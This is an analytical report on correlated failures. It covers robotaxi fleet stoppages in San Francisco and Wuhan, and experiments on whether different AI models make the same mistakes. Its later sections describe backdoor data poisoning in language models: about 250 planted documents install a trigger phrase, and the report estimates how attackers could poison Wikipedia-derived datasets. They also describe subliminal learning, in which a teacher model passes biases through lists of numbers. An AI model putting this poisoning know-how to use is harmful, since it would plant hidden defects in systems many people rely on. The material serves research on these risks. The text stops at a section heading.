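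The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes from 2021 to 2024 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, and the Poisson interval around 64 gives a reduction of 59% to 75%.

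This supports the general finding well, although the IIHS relied on companies' crash reports and on Waymo's mileage. Results for single cities are less certain. The IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures could both be right, because the analyses count different kinds of crash over different periods, but they are not interchangeable in a forecast.

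The IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

### What remains uncertain about deaths

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. For this reason, it includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category but doesn't report them separately. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

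The national rate may also be the wrong one to use, since it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary widely by location. More driving will help, but slowly. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years, and the software would change many times in that period.

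Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. It also covers only crashes that human drivers had, and software may make mistakes that people don't.

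### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits until someone answers.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began sending some cars back to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and cars began to wait at junctions. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a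 car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not continue without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

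The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, at least three in four crossings still involved no long stop. An engineer who tested one car at one dark signal would probably have seen it cross safely.

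This was a shared-demand failure, because the cars all relied on the same remote assistants and there were too few to answer them. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose, for illustration, that each assistant needs a minute per request and that 35 requests normally arrive per minute. An outage that adds 30 requests a minute causes hardly any delay, because the assistants can answer 70. An outage that adds 50 brings the total to 85, so the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After half an hour, 450 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits more than six minutes for an assistant.

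A reserve like this gives little warning before it fails. Waymo says its confirmation rule, which dates from its early deployment, had worked during smaller outages. But that means only that demand stayed below the limit in those outages, and a blackout of the same size creates more demand as the fleet grows.

City emergency staff also faced a queue when they tried to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

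The stoppages probably also cascaded. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which remote assistants freed them mattered. He suspects that Waymo's system may have treated each car as independent. He also notes that a blackout could cut off wireless communication altogether, leaving the cars with no remote help.

### The Wuhan stoppage

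Something similar may have happened in China three months later. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

Police blamed a "system failure" in a statement the next day, according to Firstpost. They said passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the investigation was continuing. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reports the malfunction only as an initial assessment.

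Later explanations are more detailed but have weaker support. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. It gives the number of cars as 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), published in August, also attributes the stoppage to a cloud system failure. Neither article cites an investigator's report. If they are right, this was a common-cause failure, because one fault directly stopped all the cars.

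The regulatory response is also only partly confirmed. Bloomberg reported in late April, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits and that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended (carried by The Straits Times as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and three ministries did not respond (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). Two rival companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

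San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that authorisations were in force again. By 3 August, about four months after the stoppage, passengers could hail Baidu's cars in three Wuhan districts. Officials had also drafted a mandatory national standard requiring a car that loses its connection to handle the situation with its own systems.

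### Why mileage could not predict the stoppages

A stopped car adds nothing to the crash count unless another vehicle hits it. The crash figures on Waymo's hub would therefore have been the same if the ambulance's patient had died during the 40-minute delay. They also leave out many other problems that don't involve a collision. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

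Counting stops per mile instead of crashes per mile would not have been enough either. Before the blackout, almost all recorded stops would have come from ordinary traffic, so the rate would have measured how often a single car gets stuck on a normal day. Waymo had driven over 100 million miles by then, but those miles included very few large blackouts, and putting more cars in a city increases the mileage without increasing the number of blackouts.

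A better unit of exposure is the fleet-year, which is one city's fleet in service for one year. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, for a total of roughly 12 fleet-years by the end of 2025. One fleet-wide stoppage in 12 fleet-years gives a 95% interval from about one stoppage every two fleet-years to one every 470. Even this interval is too narrow, because Waymo's fleets share software and remote assistants, and the early fleets were much smaller than the later ones.

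So far, the crashes that Waymo seems to have avoided probably matter far more than the harm from its stoppages. But a shared fault could make cars crash instead of stop. Suppose a faulty update reached 4,000 cars and caused one in 50 to have a serious crash before Waymo could withdraw it. Those 80 crashes would outnumber the 55 that Waymo estimates it has avoided in its whole history, and the earlier mileage would not show how likely such an update was.

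### Later stoppages

Several more incidents followed in 2026, but they can't be used to calculate a reliable rate. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing.

Flooding has disrupted Waymo's service more than once. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. After the company updated the software, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo paused service in five southern cities that month and in the Bay Area on 18 November, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports.

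On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered the same construction zone on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt, but the state banned the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The three entries were hardly independent, since the cars ran similar software and met the same roadworks. The safety hub also leaves out freeways.

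The number of these incidents that count as fleet-wide stoppages depends on the definition. A strict definition might include only the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan incident. A looser one would add the fireworks and perhaps the floods, although a company that pauses its service early may be preventing a stoppage. With two events, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate is 30 times the lower end, and with five it is seven times. Counting them all together would also mix power cuts, cloud faults, traffic jams and bad weather, which have different frequencies and need different fixes.

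### Outage drills and load tests

An operator can get a better forecast by splitting the problem in two:

rate of overloads = rate of large outages × probability that an outage overloads the reserve.

The first factor can be estimated without robotaxi data, because blackout records go back to long before robotaxis existed. If an electricity company had recorded four blackouts of this size in 40 years, the estimated rate would be one every ten years. The uncertainty interval would be wide, but much narrower than one based on a dozen fleet-years.

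The second factor can come from a load test. The operator could simulate 829 cars in a darkened city, send their requests to the real assistants on a quiet day, and increase the number of cars until the queue starts to grow. If the assistants failed at the size of the December blackout, the operator could forecast one overload in ten years before any real one had happened. The operator would need to repeat the test as the fleet grew. Outsiders can't do the calculation because Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet.

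A drill for a failure like the one in Wuhan could start with a single car on a closed road. Engineers would cut its connection and see whether it pulled over or stopped in the lane. If every car follows the same rule, they could learn a good deal about the whole fleet from this one test. A million miles of driving provides much less evidence about such failures because the cars depend on the same cloud platform. The test would show how a car responds when the platform fails, but not how often that happens.

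Smith notes that in late 2024, before the blackout, a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning for transport emergencies. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

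Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Both should help in the next blackout but would do little about a flood or a lost connection. An earthquake could cause a blackout, blocked roads and a communications failure at once. Separate drills for each of these problems could all go well without showing how the problems interact.

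## Experiments on whether different models fail together

Waymo and Baidu run different software, so a fault that stops one company's robotaxis should not stop the other's. Competing companies also develop language models separately, but using two of them to check each other makes a business safer only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving many models the same tasks and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

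### The Knight-Leveson experiment

*An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported this kind of test on 27 separately written programs. The programmers came from two universities and did not communicate. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design and repeats it with AI. Each program reads radar data and uses 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

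The test of independence starts from each program's own failure rate. If program i fails on a fraction pᵢ of the inputs and the N programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

The chance P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum of each program's chance of being the only one to fail. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails. Multiplying this by the number of inputs gives the expected number of joint failures. For example, if three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more should fail together on about three inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A count of 40 would be 21 standard deviations above the expected number.

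Knight and Leveson also counted many more joint failures than independence would predict. In a follow-up, they and a colleague traced most of these failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry. The programmers had not copied each other, but some parts of the task were harder than others. Under Eckhardt and Lee's theory, such differences in difficulty are enough to produce excess joint failures.

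### Programs written by AI agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 23 language models. Each model used a coding agent, which is software that lets a model write, run and correct programs, to write one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 test cases. Most of these 48 were very good, and 27 never failed on a million inputs.

The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 29 standard deviations more than the 115 expected. This excess does not show that the programs share many faults, because the inputs are not separate pieces of evidence about the number of faults. Within each language (Python, Rust and Pascal), two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs. Since there were only 429 inputs with joint failures in total, at least 399 must have been the same in all three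 languages.

The published totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs and one other pair failing together on ten more. Ron and colleagues found that the most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. The million inputs thus seem to have revealed mainly one misunderstanding, shared by programs in three languages and from several companies' models.

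The researchers also took the majority vote of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and added 218 to the single-program average. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, which caused about 157 failures per program on average and still caused about 131 per group.

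Apparently, 18 of the 48 programs (38%) made this mistake. A random group of three therefore has a 31% chance of including at least two that made it, which gives the group a wrong majority. If only 5% of programs had made the mistake, that chance would have been below 1%. Voting is therefore much less effective at removing common mistakes than rare ones.

### How much of the gain from voting survives

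Any one specification could easily be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, with 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three prompting strategies: a plain request, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination produced five programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests.

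They then measured "redundancy effectiveness", the reliability gain from majority voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, so their average reliability is zero. The vote goes wrong on a test only if at least two programs fail it. If the failures were independent, this would happen on 2.8% of tests, and the vote would pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, raising reliability from zero to 75%.

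Suppose a researcher forms 100 such groups and the vote is fully correct in only 33, because at least two programs failed the same test in the other 67. Voting then delivers 33/75 of the expected gain, a redundancy effectiveness of 0.44.

Nogueira and colleagues found the same figure for groups of five programs. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. The starting level depends heavily on how one averages, since only about 68% of programs that passed the screening were fully correct. Groups of three were almost as effective as groups of five, at 0.43, so adding more programs didn't bring the results closer to independence.

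The choice of model mattered most. Mixed groups of five programs had an effectiveness of 0.44 in each comparison. This fell to 0.24 when all five programs came from one model, 0.37 when they used one programming language, and 0.42 when they used one prompting strategy. Asking one model for an unconventional solution therefore adds very little diversity. The best pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 in groups of five.

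When the researchers read roughly 650 of the faulty programs by hand, the failures looked even more alike. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error, which was to account for the size of a grid but ignore its layout. Tests can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are. Programs that share an error might all fail on a new kind of input, even if they had failed different tests.

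Nogueira and colleagues also report that programs' failures overlap more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Their score for excess joint failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But this score increases with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. After adjusting for this, the correlation between two programs' failures seems to rise only from about 0.7 to just under 0.8.

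### Agreement on wrong answers

Leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, let researchers compare far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models using two leaderboards with multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers are random |
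|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that both err would choose the same one a third of the time if they picked at random. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

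Sharing a developer increased agreement between models by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face; Helm did not list architectures. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 14 points more of their shared errors than two models of average accuracy did.

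The measure only covers questions that both models got wrong, and accurate models have fewer of those, so this result doesn't show that better models fail together more often. Two models that each get 40% of questions wrong independently will both be wrong on 16%. Two models that each get 5% wrong can't both be wrong on more than 5%, even if they make exactly the same mistakes.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever they matched the key. Scores were especially inflated for models from the same company as the grading model.

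### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out a theory of it in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), using hiring as an example. They showed that firms can collectively make worse choices when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm would use alone.

Suppose a shared algorithm misses a strong applicant 10% of the time, and each of two firms would miss that applicant 15% of the time with its own method. Each firm does better with the algorithm. But if both use it, both miss the applicant 10% of the time, compared with 2.25% if they judge independently. Neither firm has a reason to switch back, because most of the benefit of using a different method goes to the applicant and the other firm.

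Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by having 20 language models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) of applicants would get no interview if the firms chose at random, compared with 75% if they all used the same model. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview, which is what we would expect from five or six firms choosing at random. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were unsuitable for the job.

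In another simulation, each firm could hire one person, and the researchers compared the results with their own ratings of the applicants. Among the markets that used language models, the highest-rated applicants were least likely to find a job when all the firms shared one randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best when the firms used the latest models from five companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

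Monoculture also helped some applicants. Those the shared model rated highly got offers from many firms and could pick the job they wanted most, as a theory by Peng and Garg had predicted. But these were simulations with a few dozen CVs and jobs, and real firms also interview people and read applications themselves.

### Two agents on the same mission

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of AI agents on jobs such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a watchlist, rather than on quiz questions. The first agent passed its work to the second, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed the rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The researchers varied the second agent and ran 6,000 missions with each pairing.

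| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Second succeeds when first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 8% |
| Smaller model, same supplier | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 3% |
| Model from Google | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 13% |

Two copies of one model both failed on 36.3% of missions, two and a half times the rate expected if they failed independently. A second copy would have saved only 8% of the missions on which the first failed. A model from a different supplier would have saved 13%, still far below the 63% expected if failures were independent.

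Before the experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that failures would be less related with a different model, and less still with a different supplier. Changing the model had a clear effect, but also changing the supplier made no consistent difference. The smaller Mistral model was the worst backup, mainly because it failed often.

In a chain like this, some joint failures are probably cascades, in which the second agent repeats the first one's mistake. But the effect also appeared when agents worked separately. In one arrangement, two copies of Mistral Small never saw each other's work, yet of the missions where at least one copy failed, both failed on about 84%.

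### Why errors can coincide without a shared fault

These results don't prove that the models share a fault. The agents' missions came from only six task generators, so one or two difficult kinds of task could explain much of the result. Suppose every model fails on a third of the missions because they are too hard, and each fails independently on 7% of the rest. Each model then fails on 38% of all missions, and any two both fail on 33.7%. That is almost exactly the result for models from different suppliers, even though this example assumes no fault in a shared component.

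Comparing rows of the table is more informative, because all the pairings faced the same kinds of task. Two copies of Mistral Small failed together only about three percentage points more often than Mistral Small and Google's model did, and this difference is a fair estimate of how much sharing a model added. The remaining excess could come from hard tasks, or from things all the models share, such as similar training data.

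Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect in multiple-choice tests. The one-in-three baseline for Helm assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive. If 70% of mistakes go to one wrong answer, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two models that choose independently will agree 49% + 4% + 1% = 54% of the time when both are wrong. This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed.

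Wrong answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that the models' real mistakes are independent and random. Two weak models with true error rates of 40% will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two strong models with true error rates of 5%, the figure is about 89%, because both actually answered most of those questions correctly.

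The missile program is a real example of a doubtful answer key. Its specification allows two mathematically equivalent ways of checking an angle, but a rounding rule can make their results differ in near-ties. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the reference program used the other, so Ron and colleagues counted the differences as failures. These programs would probably have passed if the reference program had used the same method.

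Leaked test data can also make models' errors correlate. If two models have both memorised the answers to the same half of a test, and each independently gets 40% of the other half wrong, each has an overall error rate of 20%. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, but they are both wrong on 8%. Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems from 2021, which some models may have seen. They argue that memorised solutions would mostly be correct, and correct solutions don't enter their measure of joint failures, which covers only programs that fail at least one test. Memorised wrong solutions would still count, but these are a real shared cause of failure, and models could spread them further through training data.

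Correlated errors are hardest to interpret in forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, three models have an effective sample size of only about 1.2. Removing 154 questions whose answers had probably leaked made almost no difference.

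However, every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, and this alone creates correlation. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and their forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. The errors are correlated because neither person can predict the tosses, even though they have no bias in common.

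The models probably shared some real mistakes, because most Metaculus questions are more predictable than coin tosses and the site's users were far more accurate than the models. All three models overestimated how often events would happen. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which earlier research found to be typical between human forecasters. A fairer comparison would use the correlation between individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions.

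### Predicting which models will fail together

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses some of these problems. It examines whether ordinary writing by two models can be used to predict how similar their mistakes will be. In the September study, 38 models repeatedly answered 100 open-ended prompts, and the researchers used a file compressor to measure how much the answers had in common.

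A compressor shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

The distance between two texts is close to zero if the second adds almost nothing new to the first, and close to one if they have no patterns in common. Two texts can seem similar just because they contain the same characters in the same proportions. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the characters, measured the distance again and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distance didn't explain.

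They then compared this distance with the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer, and counted only agreement beyond that level. This correction should reduce the effect of errors in the answer key, because the other models will also tend to choose a correct answer that the key marks wrong. However, their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so failures on questions that are hard for all the models still count as shared.

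Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes. The rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four of them. Corrected agreement was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different.

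A test that takes little effort can give a developer some idea of which models to combine, but it is a weak guide. A rank correlation of −0.216 leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than the baseline predicted. Similarity in meaning, perhaps the more obvious thing to check, was not a useful guide on its own.

### From test errors to real harms

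A shared error on a test isn't necessarily harmful, and the tests aren't typical of real use. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy, because they needed problems on which some programs fail and others don't. Most software companies would also want results on the easy problems, which are common in ordinary work.

The tested failures are also far more common than most serious harms. Knowing that two models both fail on 33% of missions is little help in predicting whether they would both give the same lethal dose once in ten million conversations. Failures at such low rates could be more correlated, if only very strange inputs cause them, or less correlated, if they depend on quirks of each model. To find out, researchers would need to measure very low elicitation probabilities for many models on the same queries.

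Whether shared errors coincide also depends on when people trigger them. If two chatbots misunderstand the same tax rule, their errors will usually be spread over the year, like crashes caused by a weakness in driving software. They become a coincident failure if a new law makes millions of people ask about the rule on the same day.

### One strong model or several different ones

The case for diversity is weaker when one model is much better than the rest. Suppose a strong model fails on 1% of tasks and three weaker ones each fail on 5%. If the weaker models fail independently, a majority vote among them fails on only 0.7%, slightly less than the strong model. But if voting achieves only 44% of the reduction from 5% to 0.7%, as in the study of AI-written programs, the vote fails on about 3.1% of tasks, roughly three times the strong model's rate.

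Nogueira and colleagues found that no combination of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which had a reliability of 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. They therefore recommend testing the best single model before paying for several.

A secondary test by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows that correlation can be a misleading guide to how often two agents fail together. They replaced the first of two Mistral Small agents with Grok 4.5, a much stronger model from xAI. The published rates imply that both agents then failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, or 1.7%, compared with 36.3% for two copies of Mistral Small. But their failures were more strongly correlated, because the second agent failed every time Grok did. Choosing the pair with the lower correlation would have meant choosing the two copies of Mistral Small, which failed together about twenty times as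 often.

Combining different models can be worthwhile even if they sometimes fail together. Raising reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 removes a quarter of the failures, and doing so may be cheap if a program costs a few cents to generate. For all twelve models in that study, voting with other models helped more than voting with extra copies of the same model. Voting also protects a user who doesn't know which model is best. In the missile experiment, a user who picked a program at random had a one-in-48 chance of getting the one with 10,469 failures, whereas no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs.

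The choice also depends on whether simultaneous errors do extra damage. Suppose 20 hospitals can either share one model that gets 1% of drug interactions wrong or use 20 different models that each get 2% wrong. The shared model makes half as many errors, but every hospital makes the same ones. If each error harms one patient and has no other effect, the shared model is better. But if it misses a dangerous combination that suddenly becomes common during an epidemic, the resulting injuries could fill every hospital's intensive care unit at once. Twice as many errors, spread over different drugs and dates, might do less harm.

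## Experiments on defects carried by shared training data and weights

When models from different companies fail on the same tasks, it is often unclear whether the tasks were hard or the models acquired the same defect in training. Researchers can study this by planting a defect and checking which models end up with it.

A defect can reach many systems before release. Developers collect training text from the public web, so the same bad pages can enter several companies' data. They also train new models on text written by older ones, which may pass on the older models' faults. Developers build many products by fine-tuning the same general-purpose base model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). A company can also repeat one training error across all its products. Attackers can also exploit similarities between models, since inputs that defeat one model sometimes defeat others.

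### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data that a model learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

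An attack using 250 poisoned documents worked on models of all four sizes, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough to poison models of any size reliably. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

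In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack worked.

Gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to notice. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier work had found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a fault planted during the main training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

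The study did not examine whether several companies would collect the same documents. But if the number of faulty documents needed to cause a defect stays roughly constant, a company can't rely on a large dataset to dilute them. Suppose that it takes 250 faulty documents to cause a defect, that the web contains 1,000 of them, and that ten companies each collect a random 30%. Each company gets about 300, give or take 14, so all ten models almost certainly have the defect. If each company collects only 20%, almost certainly none of the models has it. The companies can all have the defect or all avoid it just because they collect and filter data in similar ways.

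Two datasets could share only 1% of their text and still both contain all the faulty documents, so their overall overlap is a poor guide to the risk of shared defects. Widely copied sources matter more. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. These figures imply that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. Any other dataset that copied Wikipedia at the same time would contain the same edits. Outsiders can't directly measure the overlap between training datasets that companies keep secret.

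A defect with a rare trigger could also go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. If no user ever types the trigger phrase, a billion conversations without a failure provide no evidence about what happens when someone puts the phrase on a web page that many AI systems read.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. Such data may be harder to filter out than documents full of gibberish. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

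Cloud and colleagues instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the rest. They trained a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction. When asked for a favourite animal, the student in many cases named the teacher's favourite more frequently than the control did. The researchers also studied teachers with harmful tendencies, and used computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

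In the replication, the researchers gave a teacher based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model a preference for Donald Trump. When asked about politicians, its student named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control.

Filtering by content fails because the trait need not appear in any single example. Suppose the teacher's preference makes it choose a particular number 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. Nobody could see this in a list of ten numbers. But in 10,000 such lists, the number appears about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference of three standard deviations, and the student learns from all the lists.

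In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether number frequencies alone can pass on a teacher model's bias. They counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia, a family of open research models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo, another open family, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers probably matters more there. A filter for animal names would remove nothing in either case.

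### Why the starting weights matter

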